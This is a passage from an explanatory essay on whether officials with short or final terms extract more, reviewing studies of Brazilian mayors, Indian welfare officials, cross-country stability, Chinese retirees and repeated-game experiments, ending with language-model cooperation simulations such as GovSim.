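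The effect is smaller partly because the data cover a longer period. For the 2003–04 audits, the language model's coding and two sets of hand coding all point towards less theft by first-term mayors, though not every estimate is significant. The pattern changes after that. The table shows the difference between first-term and second-term mayors in each four-year term, and negative numbers mean first-term mayors were less corrupt. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than one time in ten if there were no real gap.

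| Mayoral term | Audits | Any corruption found (points) | Share of money (points) | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–04 | 658 | −6.4* | −0.55 | −0.31* |
| 2005–08 | 636 | +2.8 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2009–12 | 482 | −7.8* | +0.77* | +0.02 |
| 2013–15 | 109 | −30.3* | −3.91* | −1.04* |

Dahis and colleagues summarise this as an effect near zero from 2005 to 2012 and a large one afterwards. That is a fair summary of the results for money. But in 2009–12 first-term mayors were noticeably less likely to have any corruption on record, even though a slightly larger share of their money was corrupt. The last row also calls for caution because it is based on 109 audits. Its gap in the share of money is about twice the average share in those towns, so a few very corrupt second-term mayors could account for much of it.

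### Prosecution as a substitute for elections

Two explanations failed when Dahis and colleagues tested them. One was that newcomers elected in 2000 were unusually honest because many had needed to beat a sitting mayor. The other was that second-term mayors became more ambitious for higher office and so kept their records clean, but the share who ran for higher office did not rise. A third explanation had some support. The Workers' Party won the presidency in 2002, then doubled its number of mayors and may have recruited candidates in a hurry. In one hand-coded dataset, its first-term mayors were much more corrupt than other first-term mayors, but the language model's coding shows this tendency only weakly.

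The risk of prosecution could explain why a comparison of first and final terms finds no gap in theft. Suppose a mayor who can steal 40 faces a one-in-ten chance of a conviction that would cost him 500. His expected legal loss is 50, so he doesn't steal in either term. Voters can still punish a first-term mayor as much as before, but the legal risk alone is enough to deter him. If the chance of conviction falls to one in twenty, the expected legal loss is 25. A first-term mayor, who would also lose 60 at the polls, still doesn't steal, but a final-term mayor does, so the comparison finds a gap.

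Convictions in Brazil roughly fit this account. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely than those elected in 2000 to be convicted in a case opened within five years of their election, and the likelihood fell sharply for those elected in 2012. Similarly, in Ferraz and Finan's data, the gap between first- and second-term mayors was 1.2 points instead of 4.9 in towns with their own judge. This was mostly because second-term mayors stole less in those towns, though the difference among second-term mayors alone could be due to chance.

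The timing of enforcement fits the gap's disappearance better than its return. The total number of convictions of mayors and former mayors rose until 2013, so a mayor who took office that January did so as enforcement was reaching its height. Cases took an average of six and a half years from filing to conviction. He could hardly have known that prosecutors would be easier on his cohort, unless he had heard something not reflected in the statistics.

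*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) provides stronger evidence that legal risk deters corruption. The lottery sometimes drew the same town again, so the paper compares towns facing their first audit with towns that had already had one. Because the lottery determined which towns had been audited before, the comparison is close to an experiment. Auditors found 8 per cent less corruption in the previously audited towns. An audit also raised the chance of later legal action (a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction) by 20 per cent. An earlier version of the paper (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) reports this as a rise of about half a percentage point on a base of 2.6 per cent.

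The 2016 version also gives a simple model of how legal and electoral threats interact. A mayor's effort to steal is

γ in his final term, and γ − γβχη(γ/2 + *E*) in his first.

Here γ is high when theft carries little legal risk, β is the official's discount factor, χ is the chance that voters find out, η measures how strongly they react and *E* is the value of office. The expression after the minus sign is the gap between terms. If βχη is 0.1, *E* is 2 and γ is 4, he puts 4 units of effort into theft in his final term and 2.4 in his first. If tougher prosecution halves γ, he puts in 2 units in his final term and 1.4 in his first. Theft falls in both terms, and the gap shrinks from 1.6 to 0.6.

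The gap also vanishes if χ is zero, meaning that voters never find out. When Avis and colleagues fitted this model to 319 audits before the 2012 elections, their estimate of χ was indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason they mention is that after the sixteenth lottery the audit office stopped issuing short summaries that newspapers could use and instead posted the full reports, which averaged 85 pages and were not much use to most voters. This could have weakened the re-election incentive after 2005 even if prosecutors played no part, but it does not explain why the gap came back.

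It is uncertain how much of the fall in corruption was due to legal risk. Avis and colleagues estimated 94 per cent in 2016 and, after revising their model, 72 per cent in 2017. Their simplest check looked at mayors whose towns had two audits within one term. Corruption was 12.7 per cent lower in these towns than in towns without an earlier audit. Second-term mayors seemed to respond as much as first-term mayors, which suggests that they feared legal penalties rather than losing votes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between the two groups.

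The effect of a legal penalty can depend on which term a mayor is serving. Brazilian courts bar a mayor convicted of misconduct from running for office for at least five years. This prevents a first-term mayor from seeking reelection but takes very little from one in his second term, so only other consequences, such as arrest or disgrace, can replace elections as a deterrent in a final term.

### Governors, pre-election audits and Italian contracts

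Findings on US governors also vary with the period studied. Dahis and colleagues recount that Timothy Besley and Anne Case found in 1995 that governors taxed and spent more when they could not stand again. By 2003, with data running into the 1990s, the same economists found that the effect had weakened and even reversed. Alt and colleagues, who compared governors in a way that separated incentives from competence, traced the change to the term limits themselves. Many states had moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, so in the later data voters had already judged more of the final-term governors as incumbents and re-elected them. The competence of these governors offset the missing incentive.

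This is the filtering in Ferraz and Finan's model, but by ability instead of honesty. Avis and colleagues cite an estimate by Boragan Aruoba, Allan Drazen and Razvan Vlaicu that the possibility of re-election raises the share of US governors who work hard in their first term by 13 percentage points, and that the share of good governors rises by 8 points between the first and second terms. If those figures are right, filtering makes up for a good part of the effort lost in the final term. However, none of these studies measured theft, and a governor may raise taxes for honest reasons.

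In Puerto Rico, where auditors visited towns on a schedule rather than by lottery, Gustavo Bobonis, Luis Cámara Fuertes and Rainer Schwabe (2016) compared towns whose audit reports came out just before an election with towns whose reports came out after one. Corruption was lower in the first group, as the re-election model predicts, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Avis and colleagues point out that Brazilian mayors could not predict when they would be audited. A mayor who knows the schedule can be careful in the years that voters will read about and less careful in the others, whichever term he is in.

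Coviello and Gagliarducci's findings on Italian mayors point in the opposite direction from the Brazilian findings. An extra term for the same mayor made procurement worse, as the first section described. In Ferraz and Finan's close-election test, every mayor who narrowly won was starting a final term, whereas some of the Italian winners could still run again. In Italy, worse contracts were associated with longer service and not only with a mayor's final term.

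The Brazilian gap was almost entirely in procurement, so some of it could have the same cause. Ferraz and Finan's checks on experience make it unlikely that all of it does, but their closest comparison, which included former councillors, is the one whose result could be due to chance.

### Four years left and no election

A first-term mayor in Brazil can expect to stay in office only a little longer than a second-term one. If 40 per cent win re-election, roughly the rate Ferraz and Finan report, the average newcomer can expect 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6 years in office, against 4 for a mayor starting his final term. Under Olson's rule for seizing property, a difference of 1.6 years rarely matters. In the earlier example, rulers expecting 4 and 5.6 years would both take the mill and leave the canal.

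An official in his last permitted term no longer faces the threat of losing an election. Comparing first-term with final-term officials measures the effect of removing that threat, together with any differences in experience and in who wins reelection. This comparison is weak evidence on whether officials steal more because their time is short. A mayor also differs from Olson's ruler because the town's future taxes do not belong to him. Even if he governed for thirty years, he would gain little from the town's prosperity unless voters rewarded him for it.

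To isolate the effect of term length, a researcher would need to compare officials who cannot be re-elected but serve terms of different lengths, such as four and ten years. The re-election model predicts the same theft per year from both, because neither faces another election. Olson's argument predicts more theft per year from the four-year official, at least if officials can profit later from what they leave alone.

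Ferraz and Finan's figures allow a partial test of Olson's argument against the re-election model. A first-term mayor whose party dominates the town council should have a better chance of staying in office. Olson's argument therefore predicts that he will steal less than a first-term mayor with a weak party, while the re-election model predicts that he will steal more, because he can lose some votes and still win. The party's strength made almost no difference to theft by first-term mayors. Second-term mayors stole less when their party was strong on the council, and where it held 55 per cent of the seats the gap in theft between terms vanished. Ferraz and Finan interpret this as safe first-term mayors stealing as freely as mayors on their way out, but in their estimates the gap closes because second-term mayors steal less. One possible reason is that a mayor whose party expects to keep the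 town hall has successors to think about, much as a king has an heir.

Shorter terms might reduce theft if officials can seek re-election. Suppose a country limits mayors to eight years in office. A mayor with a single eight-year term never faces re-election. With two four-year terms, he has an election ahead of him during the first four years. With four two-year terms, he has one ahead of him during the first six, although the last election decides only two more years in office. Brazilian mayors all serve four-year terms, so researchers cannot use them to test whether the extra elections would outweigh the shorter horizon.

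## Appointed officials and insecure rulers in modern data

Most officials never face an election. A customs inspector or a hospital's purchasing officer stays until a superior removes him, so mainly the threat of dismissal restrains him. Becker and Stigler argued in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) that a government can make this threat effective by paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere.

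### Paying an official to stay honest

Olken sets out the argument in his lecture notes. An official earns *w*, could earn *v* in another job, and receives the offer of a bribe *b*. If his superiors catch him, which happens with probability *p*, he loses both the bribe and the post and earns *v*. Otherwise he keeps the bribe and his wage. He does equally well by refusing when

*w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

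If the bribe is 30 coins and the chance of detection is one in four, the job has to pay 90 coins more than the alternative.

The formula covers a single decision, but an official who is dismissed loses the extra pay for every further year he expected to serve. Suppose the bribe is 60 coins, the chance of detection is still one in four, and from next year the job pays 30 coins a year more than he could earn elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, taking the bribe gains him 0.75 × 60 = 45 coins on average and costs him 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 coins for each further year he expected to stay, so he refuses only if he expects to stay more than six further years. In his last year he has no future extra pay to lose, but a pension that he would forfeit on dismissal deters him if it is worth more than 180 coins.

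There is little direct evidence on pensions. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* reports less misconduct in American states with stronger forfeiture laws, but calls this evidence "admittedly casual". Police misconduct also includes much besides theft.

Becker and Stigler also saw that extra pay makes a post valuable, and suggested charging an entry fee equal to the value of that pay, so that the official earns no more than the market wage overall. Governors in Peru also paid to enter office, but they were buying a chance to extract rather than a salary high enough to deter extraction. Olken points out that high entry fees give the state a reason to dismiss officials without cause, since it can then sell the post again, much as the Ottoman sultan did with lifetime tax farms.

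The best test of the wage argument in Olken's lecture is a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky of public hospitals in Buenos Aires. The city began a crackdown on corruption in September 1996, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky tracked the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by about 15 per cent in the first nine months, then rose a little as monitoring relaxed. Purchasing officers' pay made no measurable difference during the strictest phase. In the laxer phase, prices fell by about 2.4 per cent more where the officer's pay was 10 per cent higher relative to what he could earn elsewhere. The model predicts roughly this, because higher pay cannot deter corruption when there is no risk of being caught and is unnecessary when being caught is nearly certain.

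### Stealing less today to steal more tomorrow

Good opportunities to steal make a job worth keeping, just as a good salary does. This is the source of the golden goose effect, which Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) measured in *Corruption Dynamics* using India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme. The scheme entitles every rural household to 100 days of paid work a year.

Local officials record who worked and for how long, and higher levels of government reimburse them. An official can steal by underpaying workers or by reporting days that nobody worked. If a man works ten days for 45 rupees a day and the official reports twenty days at the legal wage of 55, the official collects 1,100 rupees, pays him 450 and keeps 650.

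Niehaus and Sukhtankar took the official records for three districts of Orissa, in eastern India, from March to June 2007 and sent surveyors to the households named in them. Of the 1,328 households that gave interviews, only 821 confirmed that anybody had worked on a project during those months. About three quarters of the recorded money had not reached the workers.

On 1 May 2007 Orissa raised the legal daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees. Workers' actual pay did not rise, so the increase went to officials, and each invented day now brought them 15 rupees more. In the model, an official invents days until the wage from one more equals the risk it adds:

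*w* = β · π′ · *V*.

Here β is his discount factor, π′ is how much one more invented day raises his chance of losing the post, and *V* is the value of keeping it. If π′ is proportional to the number of days he invents, that number is proportional to *w*/*V*. A temporary wage rise from 55 to 70 does not change *V*, so he invents 27 per cent more days. If the rise is permanent and *V* also increases by 27 per cent, he invents as many days as before, but each one earns him more.

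This restraint is hard to see in daily-wage projects, because the higher wage both tempts officials and makes them careful. Niehaus and Sukhtankar therefore looked at the projects that paid by output, such as digging irrigation ditches, about 30 per cent of their sample. The state did not change those piece rates until August. Officials running such a project in May gained nothing extra from stealing on it, but many had daily-wage projects coming up and so had more to lose. In the example, a 27 per cent rise in *V* would cut their theft by 21 per cent.

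Theft on piece-rate projects fell by about 78 rupees a day in each village, compared with an average of 102 before the change. It also fell relative to a neighbouring district of Andhra Pradesh, where the daily wage had not risen, though the state had revised its piece rates in March. On daily-wage projects, officials reported fewer invented days of work where all the projects planned for the next two months paid by the day.

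An official might also steal less after a windfall because he has had enough, like the flies in Josephus's fable. If so, past opportunities to steal should restrain him as much as future ones. Theft did not fall in villages where all the recent projects had paid by the day, but it did in villages where only some had. Niehaus and Sukhtankar treat the second result with caution because it disappeared when they measured past projects differently. They also found no sign that superiors visited villages more often after May.

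Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimated that theft rose by 64 per cent less than it would have if the wage rise had been temporary, and the journal version (2013) gives the same figure. Where a temporary rise would have added 100 rupees of theft, the permanent one added 36. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 8 per cent (almost no restraint) to 120 per cent (a fall in total theft), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

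### What the Indian result says about tenure

Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied a change in the value of staying in a post. They did not vary or observe how long each official expected to stay, so their result supports the short-tenure claim indirectly. An official who steals less now to protect future theft should stop holding back once he has no future in the post.

Piece-rate theft recovered in June, shortly before the monsoon closed most projects. This is weak evidence that officials stole more when they had fewer weeks of future theft to protect, although Niehaus and Sukhtankar say that other factors could explain the rebound.

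Appointed officials in India do not stay in a post for long. In Gujarat, block development officers held a post for sixteen months on average, and the senior officers above them for about a year and a half. If the golden goose effect can appear in postings this short, a horizon of a few months may be enough to produce some restraint. Transfer was also a common punishment, so an official who stole carelessly could expect an even shorter stay.

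The amounts at stake help explain why such a short future mattered. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that theft in each village was about 150 times the pay of its elected head, and that theft in each block, the next level up, was about 1,100 times the pay of the development officer. Several people probably shared the money, but even a small share would be much larger than a salary. Raising the development officer's pay by half would barely change what he stood to lose.

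The same incentive makes reform harder. Permanent audits make stealing riskier today, but they also reduce what an official can expect to steal later, so he has less reason to protect his job. A one-off crackdown has only the first effect. Niehaus and Sukhtankar therefore warn that a short trial of audits may look more successful than a permanent programme would be. Taking away a post's future profits can weaken restraint for the same reason that a shorter term does.

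### Why firms pay more to secure rulers

Campante and colleagues add bribes to the model of embezzlement described in the first section. Their ruler can steal public resources or take a bribe to license them to a firm, for example by granting a mining concession. The firm pays the bribe in advance but earns its profit the next year, and only if the ruler is still in power to honour the licence.

Suppose a coin's worth of resources would earn the firm 4 coins, and the ruler can demand half of the expected profit. If α is his chance of surviving the year, each coin he licenses brings him a bribe of

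½ × 4 × α = 2α.

Stealing the coin brings him 1. He therefore steals if his chance of survival is below one half and sells licences if it is above. With γ at one half, as in the earlier example, the model gives these results:

| Chance of surviving each year | What he does | Share of resources he diverts | His corrupt income, as a share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Steals | 95% | 95% |
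| 30% | Steals | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | Either | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | Sells licences | 65% | 91% |
| 90% | Sells licences | 55% | 99% |

The values in the last column fall and then rise as the ruler's chance of staying in power increases. They fall at first because a better chance of staying makes him more willing to leave resources for next year. They rise once he is secure enough for firms to pay him well. If resources left untouched grow with weaker diminishing returns (γ above one half), the values can fall again for the most secure rulers.

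The third column, however, falls from top to bottom. The ruler with a 90 per cent chance of survival has the highest corrupt income in the table, yet he leaves the largest share of resources for the following year. Campante and colleagues count him as very corrupt because they measure what he receives. Olson's claim was about how much a ruler takes out of the economy, which in this model still declines as he becomes more secure.

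Campante and colleagues illustrate the two sides of the U with Brazil and Mexico. When Fernando Collor became president of Brazil in 1990, his party held 6.3 per cent of the seats in Congress, which impeached him in his third year. Scholars of the period describe appointees who expected to leave soon and were tempted to enrich themselves quickly. Corruption seems to have declined under his more secure successors, but Brazil also passed a new procurement law in 1993 and made officials disclose their assets, so greater security was not the only change.

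In Mexico the Institutional Revolutionary Party held the presidency for more than seventy years, and businesses routinely budgeted for a commission to the official who approved a contract. A president could not stand again, but he chose the next candidate, so his final term was not a true last period. A researcher who looked only at the term limit would have misjudged his time horizon.

### The cross-country U

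To test the model, Campante and colleagues compared countries' scores on indices of perceived corruption with political stability, measured mainly by chief executives' average tenure over the previous twenty years. With all control variables included, perceived corruption across 105 countries was lowest where leaders lasted a little over seven years. Across their main analyses, the low point was usually between seven and nine years, which they noted is close to the two four-year terms that many constitutions allow.

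The match with term limits means less than it seems to, because the curve is nearly flat around its minimum. By their estimates, countries whose leaders last an average of five or ten years score within 0.05 points of the minimum, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. An average of two years adds about 0.5 points, and an average of twenty adds about 0.3. The data may support the idea that very unstable countries are more corrupt, but they give little guidance on whether a president should serve for six years or ten.

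Stability on its own explained only 3 per cent of the variation in corruption scores. The U was clear once Campante and colleagues added income and region, and it survived many further controls. It also appeared with three different corruption indices, but this adds limited support because the indices correlate closely and all rely on perceptions. When they averaged leaders' tenure over ten years instead of twenty, the upward side of the U fell just short of statistical significance. The result also weakened in other versions, including some that measured stability by the governing party's share of seats in the legislature.

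Past turnover is also an imperfect guide to how long a leader expects to stay in office. Campante and colleagues left Switzerland out of their main results because its seven-member government rotates the presidency every year, which makes one of the world's most stable countries look extremely unstable.

A more serious problem is that instability may make people perceive more corruption even if theft has not increased, as may have happened in Indonesia after Suharto fell. If this happens often, countries with frequent changes of leader will look more corrupt than they are. Corruption can also shorten a leader's stay, so Campante and colleagues used earlier values of corruption and stability to predict later ones. The U-shaped relationship between stability and corruption remained statistically significant in some of these tests but not in others.

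Even a perfect U-shaped relationship between security in office and corruption would not confirm their explanation. The model predicts that embezzlement falls with security and bribery rises, but the indices combine the two, so a test would have to measure them separately. They cite preliminary work on Mexican states, where firms' reports of local corruption also followed a U as governors' remaining years and legislative support changed. This work is closer to the short-tenure claim because it uses the years a governor has left, but firms know much more about the bribes they pay than about money stolen from the treasury.

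### Autocrats who lasted

Clague and colleagues, including Olson, tested Olson's argument that expecting to rule longer leads an autocrat to protect property. They found a strong relationship between an autocrat's time in power and the security of property and contract rights.

Years in power are a reasonable stand-in for an autocrat's expected years left, as the first section explained. But property rights could be better under longer-serving autocrats even if no ruler ever changed his behaviour. Suppose half of all new autocrats protect property and face a 5 per cent yearly risk of losing power, while the other half plunder and face a 15 per cent risk. After ten years, about 60 per cent of the protectors remain but only 20 per cent of the plunderers, so three quarters of the surviving autocrats protect property, compared with half of the new ones. Following the same autocrats through their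 years in power would separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of plunderers losing power sooner.

Clague and colleagues found that property and contract rights were secure in lasting democracies but not in new ones. They attribute this to the rule of law and individual rights, which a country needs to keep holding free elections and which also protect owners. This agrees with Olson's view that courts, rather than politicians' time horizons, make property safe in a democracy. It also means that the relevant measure is the age of the institutions rather than the leader's tenure, since the prime minister of an old democracy may have been in office for only a month.

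### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Armed groups in eastern Congo come closer to Olson's original bandits, who either roam or settle. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra reconstructed their history village by village. When the world price of coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, jumped in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, kept rivals out and taxed the output. A rise in the price of gold did not have the same effect at gold mines. Gold is tempting for a ruler to seize, as in the earlier example of the mill and the coin, but miners can easily hide it from a tax collector.

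This is good evidence that bandits settle when regular taxation pays. It is weaker evidence about the effects of short tenure, because the price of coltan changed the reward for staying but did not directly change how long a group could expect to hold a village.

Soeren Henn, Sánchez de la Sierra and their co-authors studied what happened when an armed group lost control of the villages it taxed. In 2009 the Congolese army attacked the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda, a militia that had been taxing villages. Once the militia could no longer collect regular taxes, it began violently plundering the people it used to tax. Plunder did not increase in this way where the government negotiated with rebels instead of driving them out.

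The militia's change from taxing to looting is what Olson expected of a ruler who has no stake in next year's income. Because the same group did both, the looting cannot be explained by a more predatory group taking over. But the militia may also have wanted to punish villagers for cooperating with the army, or needed supplies once its taxes stopped. It had also already lost the villages, whereas a governor awaiting his successor still commands the police and can take money more easily than by raiding.

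### China's 59-year-olds

In China the short-tenure claim has a popular name, the "59 phenomenon", for officials who turn to graft around age 59, just before they retire. SHINE's *Graft risks rise as retirement approaches* reported figures from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that seem to support it. Of the 123 disgraced officials whose details the Communist Party's disciplinary watchdog had published by December 2013, more than half were between 51 and 60. Tian He, who edited the academy's report, said that some officials close to retirement want to profit while they still have power.

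The figure means little without the ages of officials who were not disgraced. If 60 per cent of all officials at that level are in their fifties, a random sample of 123 would include about 74 in that age group. A high share is likely because reaching senior rank usually takes a long time. Wedeman (2021), in *Flies into Tigers*, traces the careers of four of the most powerful civilian officials who fell in Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. They took between nine and about thirty years to reach senior rank.

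The ages are also from when the officials were exposed, not when they began to steal. Wedeman built a database of 250 senior officials caught under Xi and could establish when just over 170 of them became corrupt. On average they had been corrupt for 14 years, and more than a quarter for over 17. An official exposed at 59 after 14 years of corruption would have started at 45, about 15 years before retirement.

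These start dates are uncertain because they often come from prosecutors, who may charge only what they can prove. Prosecutors dated Bo Xilai's corruption to 1999, for example, but Wedeman thinks he began taking bribes in the early 1990s. Earlier start dates would further weaken the retirement explanation. But the database includes only people who were caught, and it may be missing late starters, because someone who steals once at 59 and retires gives investigators fewer chances than someone who steals for 14 years.

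Lin (2010), in *It's not age that really matters*, rejects both the 59 phenomenon and a rival "39 phenomenon", which blames officials in the prime of their careers. Lin, a professor at the party's school for officials, cites Gu Fei, a district deputy director in Chongqing who was supposed to illustrate the younger pattern. Gu had started taking bribes at 27 and kept winning promotions. One case is not enough to decide the question, but the popularity of two theories about different ages suggests how easily people find a pattern among officials who happen to make the news.

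None of this refutes the short-tenure claim, which is that officials steal faster near the end, not that they start then. An official who had taken modest bribes since he was 45 could still triple them at 59. Wedeman's figures cannot show whether this happens, because he divides the total each official took by the number of years that official was corrupt. Someone who took 100,000 yuan a year for ten years has about the same average as someone who took almost nothing for nine years and a million in the tenth.

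Any comparison of how much officials steal as they near retirement would also have to hold rank constant. In Wedeman's data, the median corrupt official took 50,000 yuan a year at county level and 300,000 at provincial or ministerial level. An official promoted from county to provincial level in his fifties may steal six times as much because his approval is worth more, even if retirement has no influence on him.

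Tian suggested raising pensions. By Becker and Stigler's reasoning, a larger pension would give a 59-year-old a reason to hold back only if a conviction would cost him the pension and he thought investigators might still come for him after he retired.

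## Repeated games with a known last round, played by people and by language models

A Chinese official who must retire at 60 knows when he will leave office, whereas a dictator who fears a coup does not, though both may expect to serve four more years. Researchers can rarely tell from records of real officials whether knowing the end date itself matters, because these men differ in so many other ways. Economists can test this in a laboratory by having two groups play the same game and changing only whether the players know which round is last.

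### Why a known ending undoes cooperation

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cheating earns a player more points whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who meet once will both cheat and get 1 point each instead of 3.

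Now suppose that they play round after round with no fixed end, and that each plans to cooperate until the other cheats and then to cheat for ever. Cheating gains a player 2 points at once and costs him 2 points in every later round. If δ is his discount factor, he does best to keep cooperating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds if δ is at least 0.5. In an experiment, the chance of another round can serve as the discount factor, as a ruler's chance of survival did in Campante and colleagues' model. With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation if the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop.

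A known last round removes this possibility. If both players know that the game ends after round ten, neither can punish the other for cheating in that round, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so they know that cooperating in round nine will not secure cooperation in round ten, and they cheat in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two perfectly self-interested players, each sure that the other is equally so, end up with 10 points each instead of 30. Economists call this unravelling. It goes further than the argument about mayors in their final term, because it predicts cheating from the first round.

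### Rolling a die for the ending

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games with a known last round to games with a random ending, using 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, games lasted one, two or four rounds, and everyone knew which. In the other half, a student rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, so the expected lengths were also one, two and four rounds. Nobody played two games with the same partner, and the students earned about $19 on average.

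The table shows how often players cooperated in the games with an expected length of four rounds. It leaves out each group's first three games, when players were still learning.

| Round | Game always ends after round four | One-in-four chance of ending after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 34.6% |

In the last round of the fixed games, players cooperated about as rarely as players who met only once (10.3 per cent). Players with the die could expect three more rounds, however many they had already played. The groups also differed in round one, when both expected a game of four rounds, so the known ending affected behaviour from the start. An official with a four-year final term and a ruler with a one-in-four chance of losing power each year have the same expected tenure on their first day. If they resemble Dal Bó's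 students, the official will behave somewhat worse than the ruler that day and much worse by his fourth year.

The die games also test short horizons without a countdown. Players cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 per cent when the chance was one half and 37 per cent when it was three quarters. This is cleaner support for the short-tenure claim than any of the data on officials, because Dal Bó changed only the chance of continuing.

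Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, for which the same calculation as above gives minimum discount factors for cooperation of 0.54 and 0.45. When the chance of another round was one half, which lies between the two, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds under the first set and 19 per cent under the second. Even 19 per cent is low. A long enough horizon makes cooperation possible, but players who expect each other to cheat will still cheat. In a later study, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had each person play between 23 and 77 games of random length. Cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience in games where the horizon was too short to sustain it.

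In these games the victim can retaliate in the next round. Sicilian farmers under Verres could only abandon their land or wait for a trial, so a longer horizon may restrain an official less than it restrains a student whose partner has equal power.

### How slowly people learn to cheat early

The unravelling argument predicts no cooperation in a four-round game, yet a third of Dal Bó's players cooperated in the first round. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) studied whether people reason their way to cheating if they play often enough. In some previous experiments, players cheated earlier as they gained experience, and in others they cheated later.

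Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the data from five of those experiments and ran a new one, in which students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds. Players took time to settle on what the paper calls a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round or until their partner cheated, and cheating from then on. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperating and cheating. As they stopped doing so, cheating in the early rounds became rarer, which hid that players were gradually choosing earlier rounds to start cheating. They did this because the best reply to a partner who will start cheating in round five is to start in round four.

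The breakdown of cooperation moved earlier very slowly. In the eight-round games, cooperation broke down after about six rounds at first and after four or five rounds in the last few of the thirty games. In the eight-round games with the more favourable payoffs, cooperation in round one rose to nearly 90 per cent by the end of the session.

Embrey and colleagues also explain why longer games begin more cooperatively. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose a player thinks his partner will either cooperate until cheated or cheat from the start. In a two-round game, cooperating is worthwhile only if he is certain his partner will cooperate. In a four-round game he needs to think the chance is above 20 per cent, and in a ten-round game above 6 per cent. A longer game offers more rounds of mutual gain, while a player who trusts a cheat still loses out in only one round. The experiment included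 four-round and eight-round games with payoffs chosen to make this required chance the same, and players cooperated in round one at similar rates. Length seemed to matter because it changed what players stood to gain, not because a distant end made it harder to reason backward.

David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even a selfish player should cooperate for a while if he believes enough partners will reward cooperation and punish cheating. It was unclear how long such partners would keep behaving this way. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) tested this by having the same people play for almost a month. The 94 who finished each played about 375 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For about a week, players cheated earlier and earlier in the games, and then the timing stopped moving earlier.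 By then, about 60 per cent of them had switched to cheating late in the game, usually between rounds seven and ten. The other 40 per cent almost never cheated first, although they earned less than the others every day from the second day on.

These stubborn cooperators probably made it worthwhile for the others to wait. The players also knew they would return for weeks and may have guessed they would meet the same anonymous people again, so this longer horizon could explain some of their restraint.

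Real officials usually serve only one final term, so they have little chance to learn to start cheating in its first year. The experiments therefore suggest that extraction would rise late in a final term. Ferraz and Finan's main analysis of Brazilian mayors compares whole terms, so it could miss much of such a rise.

### A common pot and a shared lake

Many thefts from a treasury have no single victim, so the public goods game is a closer model. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a common pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. A contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Players typically start by giving around half of their tokens. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran this game for ten rounds in 2008. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural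 Games*, reports that contributions in the 2008 data fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. Because the fall begins well before the end, the known last round cannot be its only cause. Many people give as long as others do, and cut back when they see someone taking advantage.

When a shared resource regrows, using it up in a known last round can be part of the best cooperative plan. Suppose five people fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100. They can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they know that the twelfth month is the last and care nothing about the lake afterwards, their best joint plan is to take 50 tonnes for eleven months and then all 100. Olson expected the same of an autocrat with a year left. Cooperation has failed if they empty the lake in month three, which each fisherman has reason to help do because a tonne he leaves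 becomes two, of which his share is only 0.4.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this kind for large language models, the software behind chatbots. Several copies of a model play fishermen, shepherds or factory owners who share a resource, which is lost for good if they take too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents who choose their monthly harvests in private. In one version, researchers add a warning that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim for at most twelve simulated months with somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B.

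GovSim's scoring counts how long the resource survives, which suits its purpose of testing whether models can restrain themselves at all. But a team that knew month twelve was the last would catch less in total if it left fish in the lake, and a warning about next month would give it no reason to leave any. To study short horizons with GovSim, a researcher could tell some teams which month is the last, tell others that the fishing might continue, and compare the two groups' catches in month twelve.

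### Language models and the chance of another round

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, were among the first to have language models play repeated games. Teo summarises the main result as the models playing well where self-interest is rewarded, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and poorly where two players have to coordinate.

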